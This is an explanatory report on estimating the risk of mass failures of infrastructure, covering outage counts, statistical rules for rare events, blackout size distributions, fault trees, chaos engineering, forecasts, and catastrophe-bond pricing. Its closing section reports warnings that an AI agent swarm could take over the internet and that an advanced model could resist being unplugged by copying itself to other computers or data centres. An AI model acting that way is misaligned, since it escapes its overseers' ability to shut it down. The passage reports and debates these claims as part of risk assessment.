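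None of this proves that the rate had stayed the same. Suppose hurried patching had doubled it to 2.4 a week. Four outages in one week would then be about 4.8 times as likely as at the old rate, which is fairly good evidence for a doubling. But October was quiet, and Downdetector called the count for the past 30 days typical, which would mean about five outages. Five outages in 30 days are about 5.3 times as likely at the old rate as at double the rate, so the whole month favours no change over the doubling that the bad week suggested.

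The monthly comparison would be misleading if the rate rose only in November, when Microsoft's patches surged. A longer count would help, because over eight weeks we should expect about 10 large outages at the old rate and about 19 at double that rate.

### What complaints can and cannot measure

The total number of complaints looks more alarming than the number of outages because one outage, at Microsoft, produced most of them. Gioino reports 6.4 million complaints in the seven days to 17 November, four times the number in a typical week, and about 61 per cent of them concerned Microsoft. Without that outage, the total would have been about 2.5 million, compared with 1.6 million in a typical week. The high total was therefore due much more to one very large failure than to a general breakdown.

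Downdetector's figures are based on user complaints, which can't show what caused an outage. A customer who can't open a banking app doesn't know whether the bank installed a bad patch, was attacked or ran out of server capacity. Giles's remark that nothing linked the outages must therefore rest on what the operators said.

Some failures hardly appear in Downdetector's data. The public does not use the NSA's classified network, so people would not notice if it went down. This is a serious gap, because the NSA outage is the only one that an official has specifically tied to patches for faults that AI helped find. If hurried patching mostly disrupts the internal systems of agencies, hospitals and factories, it could become much more common without raising Downdetector's count. The theft of a database may also go unnoticed for months, because the website it came from keeps working.

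Leaving aside the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's US and UK data have fallen since about 2022, so AI-linked failures have not been common enough to reverse the trend in outages that the public notices. But a fall in the number of outages doesn't mean that the worst ones are getting smaller. Microsoft's outage was the largest Downdetector had recorded since the AWS failure of October 2025, and Giles said that the internet has "foundational points" whose failure affects everyone. Assessing the risk of mass failure therefore requires knowing how large the biggest outages are as well as how often outages happen.

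### How far the week should change an estimate

The ground stop should noticeably raise estimates of the risk of *accidental* mass failure in air travel. Funk calls it the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years, counting the one on the day of the 11 September 2001 attacks, while other journalists call it the second since those attacks. The earlier accidental stop was in January 2023, after contract workers deleted critical files. A simple base rate therefore rises from one accidental stop in 25 years to two, or from 4 to 8 per cent a year. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 per cent. Neither event had a known connection with AI.

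Estimates of the risk of mass failure through *hurried repair* should rise only a little. Clayton's statement is good evidence that patches for AI-found faults can take down an important network, but this was already plausible, and the NSA outage affected only one agency's internal network. A larger increase would be reasonable if investigators found that Chase and Apple had also been installing urgent security fixes.

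The week's outages should hardly change estimates of mass failure by *attack*, because accidental outages are evidence only about how far damage spreads. One router at a remote site disrupted most of the country's air traffic centres, but this adds little to the estimated total risk. For example, someone who put the chance of a break-in at 10 per cent, and the chance of wide damage after a break-in at 10 per cent, would have estimated the total risk at 1 per cent. Raising the second figure to 12 per cent would bring the total to only 1.2 per cent. Anyone who raised the total much further because they thought the Microsoft outage or the ground stop was an attack should reverse that change, now that the operators have traced both to other causes.

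## Can measurements and models show that a sudden failure is near?

Seven outages in one week are too few to change most estimates much. Longer records of past failures contain more information, and engineers can also test the systems. Most available methods help estimate how likely a failure is or how large it could be. Only a search for early-warning signals could show that a failure is near, and it can work only if the system weakens gradually.

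### Inference from no events

Suppose a country's payment system has run for 30 years without a mass failure. The chance of one next year is low but not zero. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate such chances. If an event has happened *S* times in *T* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is

P = (*S* + 1) / (*T* + 2)

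With no failures in 30 years, the formula gives a yearly chance of failure of 1/32, or about 3 per cent. It assumes that this chance is constant and that, before anyone looks at the record, every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible.

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit instead. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty quiet years give a limit of about 10 per cent a year. The true risk could be higher, but then the chance of 30 quiet years in a row would have been less than one in 20. The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming that no patient had died in their series of operations.

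An upper limit on a risk is a poor estimate of the risk itself. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate, which is 1.3 per cent for the payment system. They also warn that combining several upper limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose a bank relies on ten independent services, none of which has failed in 30 years. Ten separate limits of 10 per cent imply a 65 per cent chance that at least one will fail next year. But the ten services as a group have also gone 30 years without a failure, so applying the rule of three to the group gives a limit of only 10 per cent.

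Another flaw in Laplace's rule is that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for ten years and want the chance of another ten years without one. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 67 per cent, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that avoids this problem. After *T* years without an event, the chance of another *t* years without one is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For the payment system, this gives a 3.2 per cent chance of a failure in the next year and a 25 per cent chance in the next ten.

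This formula and Laplace's original rule probably both overstate the risk of things that have never happened. With no record, Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance in the first year. The essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* says the rule would have given even odds of nuclear war in 1950. It recommends basing the starting chance on similar cases instead. If the payment system had a 2 per cent chance of failing in its first year, the estimate after 30 years without a failure would be just over 1 per cent.

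These corrections matter much less than a change in conditions. Laplace's rule and the rule of three both give a quiet 1997 the same weight as a quiet 2025 when estimating next year's risk. If AI-aided attacks and emergency patching became important only in 2026, there may be just one relevant year. Laplace's rule then gives one in three rather than one in 32, and the rule of three does not apply because it needs at least 30 observations. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of starting date, so neither figure is very reliable.

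A record without failures also cannot reveal a recent rise in risk. A constant risk of 0.5 per cent a year gives an 86 per cent chance of 30 years without a failure, and that chance is still 78 per cent if the risk jumps to 10 per cent in the last year. The method therefore works best for hazards that stay much the same for decades, such as severe cold.

### Size distributions

Smaller failures can provide evidence about larger ones. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, studied 427 North American blackouts between 1984 and 1998. Large ones were much more common than standard methods imply, because the sizes of the larger blackouts roughly followed a power law:

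P(size > *x*) is proportional to *x*^(−*α*)

If *α* is 1, doubling the size halves the chance. Under a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights, the chance falls far faster.

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) reports that the grid of western North America had about five blackouts a year of 100 megawatts or more, with a mean size of about 1,500 megawatts and a standard deviation of about 4,500. If sizes followed a normal distribution with those values, a blackout of 30,390 megawatts or more would happen about once in three billion years, but one of exactly that size happened in August 1996. Blackouts above 10,000 megawatts come about every 11 years on average.

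The normal distribution is a weak comparison, but *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) also tested the Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for equipment failures, and found that it fitted much worse than a power law. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists similar results from New Zealand, China, Norway and Sweden. In European data, a power law described only the largest failures, fewer than a fifth of the total, according to *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009). Mass failure warnings concern these largest failures, so even a long record contains few useful cases.

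When sizes vary this much, averages are nearly useless. Carreras, Newman and Dobson calculate that the mean blackout size in a single year falls within 500 megawatts of the true mean only about 15 per cent of the time. Several years of small blackouts are therefore not evidence that large ones have become less likely. In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2004) suggest that preventing small blackouts could even lead operators to run a grid closer to its limits, which would make large blackouts more likely.

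Researchers disagree about the cause of the power law. The 2004 study of 427 blackouts proposed that rising demand and the upgrades that follow blackouts together keep a grid near a critical point. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned this after adding four more years of data. They found that about 30 per cent of blackouts happened in July and August, and that blackouts had become more frequent since 1999. They also found a power law, with *α* equal to 1. An analyst can use the power law without knowing why it holds, but should not assume that the yearly number of blackouts is constant.

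Estimating the chance of a blackout larger than any on record is much harder. Hines and colleagues extended the power law to calculate a "100-year blackout" for North America of 186,000 megawatts, three times the size of the one in 2003. They put *α* at 1.2, give or take 0.1. The same formula gives about 300,000 megawatts if *α* is 1.1, and about 125,000 if it is 1.3. The formula also doesn't account for the boundaries between grids. The whole western grid carries only about 150,000 megawatts, so a failure there could not reach 186,000.

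No blackout has yet covered all of either of North America's two main grids, so nobody knows whether the power law holds at that size. When Carreras, Newman and Dobson added one imaginary blackout of the entire western grid to their 22-year record, their estimate of the risk from large blackouts rose almost fivefold. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, note that some models produce only very small or very large blackouts. If real grids behave like that, small blackouts are a poor guide to the largest ones. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, accept that extrapolation involves "considerable inherent uncertainty" but think it is better than ignoring the largest events. That seems right, as long as the forecaster gives a range of estimates.

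The method probably would not work for software. The number of computers that a faulty update crashes depends mainly on how many customers the supplier has. Data from hundreds of incidents at small suppliers would therefore be of little use for estimating the damage that the largest supplier could do.

### Early-warning signals

A ball in a deep bowl rolls quickly back to the bottom after a nudge. In a shallow dish it takes longer to return and wanders further. Many systems change in a similar way as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. The simplest description is a first-order autoregressive model:

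*x*(next) = *φ* × *x*(now) + a random disturbance

Here *x* is the distance from the normal state, such as how far a voltage is from its usual value, and *φ* is the share of that distance that remains one step later. If the disturbances have a variance of 1, the variance of *x* is

1 / (1 − *φ*²)

This is 1.3 when *φ* is 0.5 and 10.3 when *φ* is 0.95. A disturbance halves in one step in the first case and in about 14 steps in the second. An engineer would therefore watch for fluctuations becoming larger (rising variance) and lasting longer (rising autocorrelation).

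In simulated power grids, rising variance has been a more reliable warning sign than rising autocorrelation. Ghanavati, Hines and Lakoba (2013), in *Investigating early warning signs of oscillatory instability in simulated phasor measurements*, found that the variance of voltages rose steadily as a small grid approached the point where swings in power grow out of control. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) reports that voltage variance also rose substantially with demand in a standard model of the New England grid. Autocorrelation rose early enough to be useful in only a few of the quantities studied. The location of the measurements also matters. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) reports that some points in another simulated grid gave no clear warning.

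Some evidence comes from the western blackout of August 1996. In 2012 Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez, Paul Hines and Christopher Danforth found signs of critical slowing down in measurements taken before it. But they chose that record because it ended in a blackout, and Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why this can mislead. They simulated an animal population under conditions that never changed, so no tipping point was approaching. In 266 of 1,000 runs the population still collapsed by chance. Many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, because a population that dies out by chance first drifts far from its normal size, and that drift looks like critical slowing down.

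A fair test of a warning signal would include many stressful days on which the grid survived. Even a good signal will produce mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of approaching collapses but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. If the grid collapses once in ten years, operators will get about 36 false alarms in that time. They could tolerate this if they only had to start a spare generator each time, but not if they had to cut power to a city.

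A true alarm can also lead to the wrong response, as it did before the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, when the measures that reduced the power swings also raised the voltage.

A faulty update gives no signal of this kind. Fluctuations grow when a system is becoming less able to return to normal. But just before CrowdStrike sent out its faulty update in July 2024, the computers it was about to crash were handling everyday disturbances as well as they had the week before. Similarly, careful monitoring might reveal an attacker who waits quietly inside a network before wiping it, but measuring the system's stability would not.

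### Fault trees and near misses

Engineers can also estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened by combining the risks of faults that have happened. A *fault tree* starts with the disaster and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong. In the earlier hospital example, each of the two emergency generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If the mains fail once every two years and these faults are independent, the hospital should lose all power once in 20,000 years (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 a year). When any one of several rare faults would be enough to cause the disaster, engineers add the probabilities instead of multiplying them.

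The result can be badly wrong if the tree omits a dependency. If a tenth of the generators' failures have shared causes, the figure becomes about once in 1,850 years.

The nuclear industry provides the best-known test of the method. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three cases of core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or five if each of the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 is a separate case. The observed rate is therefore one per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years, four to ten times the predicted rate.

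This comparison is somewhat unfair to the 1975 study because it examined two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Excluding Chernobyl and counting Fukushima as one accident leaves two accidents, while the prediction implied between 0.5 and 0.75. If the prediction were correct, two or more accidents would still happen by chance between 9 and 17 per cent of the time.

Still, such calculations are probably too optimistic. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the calculations cannot account for links between a reactor's protections and the events those protections guard against. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) also concludes that the industry underestimated cascades. However, it notes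 that operators make repairs after each accident, so the historical rate may overstate today's risk.

Near misses provide a partial check. Analysts take the faults that occurred in a real incident and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too, as the US nuclear regulator has done for decades. Suppose that 20 times in five years, only a single backup line kept an air traffic network running, and that the backup fails one time in 200. The expected number of shutdowns over those five years is 0.1 (20/200), or a risk of about 2 per cent a year, even though the network has never shut down.

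Near misses are common, but companies have little reason to report an incident that did no visible harm. And if the one-in-200 figure comes from a fault tree that omits a shared power supply, the near-miss estimate will be too low as well.

Neither method gives a reliable probability for an attack. Two generators may each fail by accident one time in a hundred, but an intruder can disable both. A fault tree is still useful against attackers because it shows which combinations of faults they would need to cause, and whether any single fault would be enough.

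### Direct tests

Besides making calculations, operators can test their systems directly. The safest direct test is *dependency mapping*, in which engineers list what each system needs and compare the list with records of which computers contact each other. Before October 2025, this might have revealed that Amazon's Redshift service sent user lookups from every region to Virginia. But a map shows only that two systems are connected, not what happens when one malfunctions, so it would not have revealed how AWS's support site would react to incorrect responses from the account system.

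To discover that, someone has to cause a fault deliberately, which engineers call *fault injection*. In 2011 Netflix described a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down its own working servers, according to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025). Netflix's engineers explain in *Chaos Engineering* (2017) that the program picks the servers at random, and that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were using similar techniques. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) sets out the usual principles:

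1. Predict how the fault will affect the service.
2. Choose a kind of fault that happens in reality.
3. Cause it in the live system.
4. Repeat the test continuously and automatically.
5. Keep the side effects small.

The third principle, testing on the live system, is the controversial one. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) explains that a test copy is usually smaller than the real system and may have artificial traffic, so tests on it can miss defects. But a live test can corrupt data, disrupt customers and cost money. A power company can't reasonably cause random faults in a working grid, so it has to rely more on simulators and spare equipment.

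It is hard to know how many outages fault injection has prevented, and Amazon and Microsoft have both had very large ones since adopting such techniques. Passing the tests is also evidence only about the kind of fault tested. If 300 random server failures cause no outage, the chance that the next one will is at most about 1 per cent, by the rule of three. That limit does not apply to a different fault, such as the slow program that overwrote DynamoDB's addresses.

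The most realistic test is a *shutdown exercise*, in which an organisation switches off a whole service and tries to manage without it. Facebook regularly took entire data centres offline before its outage of October 2021, when a faulty command cut the network connecting all its data centres. The company said that it had never rehearsed losing that network, but that earlier exercises helped engineers bring services back without overloading them. Exercises can shorten a failure even if they don't predict it.

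Tests can also cause a sudden failure. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running after a power cut. A hospital or water company should therefore test a small part of its system first, at a quiet time, with staff ready to switch everything back on.

Direct tests are particularly useful for AI systems that control equipment, because there are few past failures to learn from. Engineers can feed false sensor readings to a copy of the AI in a simulator and check whether its fixed limits block dangerous commands. Operators can also switch the real AI off for a shift, which would show whether enough people still know how to run the equipment without it.

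### Matching methods to failures

The table omits inference from no events, which gives at best a starting estimate for any of these failures.

| Failure | Most useful methods | What they can show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual overload | Size distributions, early-warning signals, fault trees | How often failures of each size happen, and perhaps that one is near | The chance of sizes never seen |
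| Common-mode software fault | Dependency mapping, fault injection, near misses | How many systems share a component, and how well they recover | Faults that no test triggers |
| Attack | Dependency mapping, fault trees without probabilities, shutdown exercises | What an attacker would have to disable, and how long recovery would take | Whether and when anyone will attack |
| Error by an AI controller | Fault injection in a simulator, near misses, exercises with the AI switched off | Whether fixed limits or staff would stop a bad command | Situations that nobody thought to simulate |

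## What probabilities do forecasters, insurers and markets give?

Engineers can show what an attacker would have to disable, but not how likely anyone is to do it. People who need a probability can ask forecasters for one, or estimate one from what investors charge to take on the risk. The published figures range from one in three to one in ten thousand, largely because they refer to very different disasters.

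### The expert panel and AIRO

The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. In September it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models answer similar questions. The table uses figures from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

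| AI-caused catastrophe | Expert panel | AIRO, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | – | 0.01% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that publishes the median forecast of four AI models. The institute picks the highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, taking only one from each model family. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

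At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5 per cent. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must both have given between 4.5 and 7.5 per cent. The agreement among three of the models counts for less than it would among independent forecasters, because all four come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their errors were as correlated as those in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (0.77), the four would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters by Kohli's formula.

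AIRO has separate forecasts for cyber incidents, which are closer to the subject of the 2026 warnings. Their thresholds combine deaths, illness and economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The institute counts cumulative harm, so a thousand ransomware attacks costing $220 million each would reach this threshold even if no power grid or payment system failed. A 12-hour national blackout would be a mass failure but would probably fall far short of the threshold.

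A week-to-week change in AIRO's cyber figures is also hard to interpret. The models may have found new evidence, or the institute may have replaced one of them with a higher-scoring model that tends to give more pessimistic forecasts. Comparing the same model's forecasts before and after the change would help separate these causes.

Some questions on public forecasting platforms attract almost no forecasters. Metaculus' *dates that openai reports an ai reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025) had only one, who expected OpenAI to report a "critical" level of cyber risk in April 2027. That forecast therefore lacks the advantages of combining many people's estimates. The question also concerns how OpenAI rates its own AI, and a model could reach that level without anyone using it to attack a power company.

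### From Tetlock's experts to AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute builds on the work of its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, according to its *About FRI*. Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that these experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts did worse than obscure ones.

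Tetlock's later findings were more encouraging. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of thousands of volunteers. Each year the two researchers picked the most accurate 2 per cent, whom they called superforecasters. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they largely kept their lead in later years. They tended to start from base rates and to revise their forecasts often, in small steps.

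In July 2026 one AI model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy, which uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A bank that wants to know whether interest rates will rise by March can reasonably ask a leading model. But Tetlock's tournament and ForecastBench both measure accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough to score, and few of those concern disasters.

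Good forecasters can also disagree widely about disasters. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. AIRO's figure of 12.3 per cent is close to the experts' median, although ForecastBench compares the models with superforecasters. Four years of AI progress may justify a higher figure than the superforecasters gave, but the models' accuracy on ordinary questions can't show whether it does.

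### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For a single question it is

(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)²

The first part is the same for everyone, so only the second part separates good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 per cent. A forecast of 1 per cent has an expected score of 0.0099, and a forecast of 5 per cent has an expected score of 0.0115. The second forecast exaggerates the danger fivefold but scores only 0.0016 worse. Forecasting 50 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent worsens the expected score by 0.01, about six times as much, for an error that would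 rarely matter. A forecaster can therefore do very well on a test made up mostly of ordinary questions while being badly wrong about disasters.

Such a small difference is hard to distinguish from luck. In this example, the expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 100 independent questions. The opposite mistake takes much longer to detect. If the true chance is 5 per cent and a complacent forecaster says 1 per cent, the number rises to about 475. After 20 questions there is still a 36 per cent chance that no disaster has happened, and the complacent forecaster would then have the better score.

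If researchers asked one question a year about a global cyber disaster, they would need 475 years to collect 475 questions. They could collect questions faster by including floods, epidemics and bank failures, but a forecaster who is well calibrated on floods may not be well calibrated on cyberattacks.

### What the Microsoft outage cost insurers

Insurers lose money if they charge too little, so they have reason to estimate these risks carefully. They also have to estimate the losses from each large failure soon after it happens. Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) collects three estimates for the outage of 12 November, from the risk analysts CyberCube, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS and the broker Acrisure. A fourth, from the investment firm Euler ILS, appears in Willard (2026), *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below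 cyber cat bond attachments*. For comparison, the table includes CyberCube's early estimates for two previous failures, from Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) and Carrier Management (2025).

| Failure | Source of estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| AWS, October 2025 | CyberCube | $38 million to $581 million |
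| Microsoft, November 2026 | CyberCube | Probably under $100 million, at most $350 million |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Morningstar DBRS | $300 million to $500 million |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Acrisure | $700 million |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Euler ILS | $100 million to $1 billion |

The Microsoft estimates are small for such a large outage. CyberCube says this is because most companies don't need email to complete a sale, and their staff could communicate in other ways (Actuarial Post, *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*). Another reason is that many policies cover only malicious attacks. Those that cover a supplier's technical failure usually start paying after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours. The outage lasted longer than that, but customers still have to prove they lost income (Hinton, 2026, *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*).

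Insured losses are therefore a poor measure of how seriously a failure affects the public. The ground stop of 13 November lasted less than five hours, so even a policy that covered such an event might have paid nothing. When insurance does apply, it covers only part of the cost. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10 to 20 per cent of that.

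### A probability from a bond price

Insurers pass some of their largest risks to investors through *catastrophe bonds*. The insurer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. Investors earn the interest on those assets plus a yearly premium from the insurer. If a disaster costs the insurer more than an agreed amount, called the *attachment point*, the company uses the investors' money to pay the insurer. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

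Beazley, a British insurer, sponsored the first such bond for cyber risk in January 2023. On 23 November 2026 it began seeking at least $200 million from its fifth bond through PoleStar Re, a Bermuda company (Evans 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). The example here uses the fourth PoleStar Re bond, which investors bought in November 2025.

According to Artemis, a news service that covers these bonds, investors in Class A, the bond's safest part, start to lose money if a single cyber event costs Beazley more than $1 billion, and lose everything at $1.4 billion. The modelled chance of an event passing the $1 billion threshold was 0.98 per cent a year. The modelled *expected loss*, the average share of the investors' money lost per year, was 0.82 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average loss of about 84 per cent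 of the investors' money if an event passes the threshold.

The company first offered investors a premium of 7 to 8 per cent a year. Artemis reports that the final price was below the middle of that range, so Class A paid less than 7.5 per cent. If investors wanted only to break even on average, the premium would equal the expected loss, and the chance they had in mind would be

implied probability = premium / average share lost = 7.5% / 0.84 ≈ 9%

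This is nine times the risk model's figure, but investors want to earn much more than their expected loss, to compensate for the chance that the model is wrong and for holding a bond that may be hard to sell. If they required four times their expected loss, for example, the implied probability would be only 2.2 per cent. The price therefore suggests that investors put the yearly chance below 9 per cent, but doesn't show how far below. They can't have believed it was one in three, because they would then have expected to lose about 28 per cent of their money each year in return for a premium of less than 7.5 per cent.

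The Microsoft outage came nowhere near triggering such a bond. The top of Euler's range was a $1 billion loss for all insurers combined. Class A pays only if Beazley alone loses more than $1 billion, and the riskier Class B starts paying when Beazley's own losses reach $600 million.

### Disasters that the price leaves out

The bond pays out based on Beazley's own losses, so a disaster that Beazley's policies exclude can't trigger it. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and the failure of public infrastructure such as the power grid. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required standalone cyber policies sold there to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. If Volt Typhoon shut down American water and power during a war, the bond's investors could lose little even if it were the worst cyberattack in history.

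The price also reflects the opinions of few people. Beazley had only $670 million of cyber bonds in late 2025, and investors seldom trade them, so new evidence may take months to affect a price. Demand can move the price too. Investment funds with spare cash that want something unrelated to the stock market may accept a lower premium even though they think the danger is unchanged.

The largest disasters may have no useful insurance price. A September 2026 report by Swiss Re, one of the biggest reinsurers, and the London School of Economics concluded that extreme cyber losses across many policyholders, and wider failures of critical infrastructure, "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity" (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). It recommended that governments share the cost. Swiss Re would benefit from this, but the size of the market supports the report's conclusion about capacity.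 CyberCube put its upper estimate for the Microsoft outage, $350 million, at about 2 per cent of the world's cyber insurance premiums, which implies total premiums of roughly $17.5 billion a year. Damage of $220 billion, the AIRO threshold, would be more than 12 times that.

### Bridgewater's one in three beside the other figures

| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater | "Economically destabilizing" cyberattack | Year to mid-November 2027 | 33% |
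| Beazley bond, from the price | One cyber event costs Beazley over $1 billion | One year | Below 9% |
| Beazley bond, from the risk model | The same | One year | 0.98% |
| AIRO | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity | Year from September 2026 | 0.01% |

Bridgewater's figure is more than 3,000 times AIRO's, but the two are consistent, because an attack could close the banks for a week and start a recession without killing anyone.

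The comparison with the bond is closer, though it requires some guesswork. It assumes that "economically destabilizing" means at least $10 billion of damage, that Beazley bears a tenth of all insured cyber losses, and that insurance covers 10 to 20 per cent of the damage, as Parametrix estimated for CrowdStrike. On these assumptions, a $1 billion loss for Beazley would correspond to $50 billion to $100 billion of damage worldwide, so the bond covers a disaster five to ten times as large as Bridgewater's.

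Larger disasters are rarer. If the frequency of attacks falls in proportion as the damage threshold rises (a power law with *α* equal to 1), a one-in-three chance of a $10 billion attack implies these yearly chances for larger ones:

| Damage of at least | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 33% |
| $50 billion | 8% |
| $100 billion | 4% |
| $220 billion | 2% |

On these assumptions, Bridgewater's view implies a 4 to 8 per cent chance of a disaster large enough to trigger the bond, which is compatible with the bond's price. That is still four to eight times the risk model's 0.98 per cent, but it was 34 times before the adjustment. Different definitions could therefore account for much of the gap.

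The result depends heavily on *α*, which nobody has measured well for cyberattacks. If *α* were 0.5, large attacks would be more common, and Bridgewater's view would imply a 12 to 17 per cent chance of triggering the bond. Investors would then clearly have disagreed with Bridgewater. They also set their price in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and may have become more worried since. If the fifth bond has similar terms, comparing its premium with this one's will help show whether they have, because both prices include the extra payment investors usually demand.

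The remaining gap could also come from attacks that insurers exclude but Bridgewater's definition presumably covers. But the bond covers accidents as well as attacks, so the chance of an attack alone triggering it must be lower than the figures in the table. A direct comparison would require estimates from Bridgewater, the expert panel and AIRO's models for the same event, with the same threshold and deadline.

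## What separates a credible warning from alarm?

Bridgewater put the chance of a destabilising attack at one in three, while the price of Beazley's bond suggests that investors expected large losses to be much rarer. Few readers can reproduce either estimate, but they can examine the reasoning and evidence offered for a warning, and what its author stands to gain or lose.

A feature of a warning is useful evidence only if it appears more often in warnings that come true than in those that do not. Nobody has kept the records needed to measure this for critical infrastructure, so the case for each of the seven indicators below rests mostly on reasoning.

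### Seven indicators

A stated mechanism gives critics something to test. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this "is not a credible warning". He objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break into the computers, keep control of them or escape the police (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*).

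A warning that doesn't specify how a failure would unfold is weaker, but it could still be right, since even people who know a system's weak points seldom foresee the exact chain of events. Too much detail can also mislead, because a vivid story seems more likely than a vague one. If a story has four steps and each has an even chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has about a 6 per cent chance.

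When a warning explains how the failure would happen, others can look for the weak step. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people could not unplug an advanced model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need specialised machines that exist almost only in data centres. That is a strong argument against the idea of a model hiding on home computers, but Tait's claim of "zero chance" goes too far, because a model might copy itself to somebody else's data centre.

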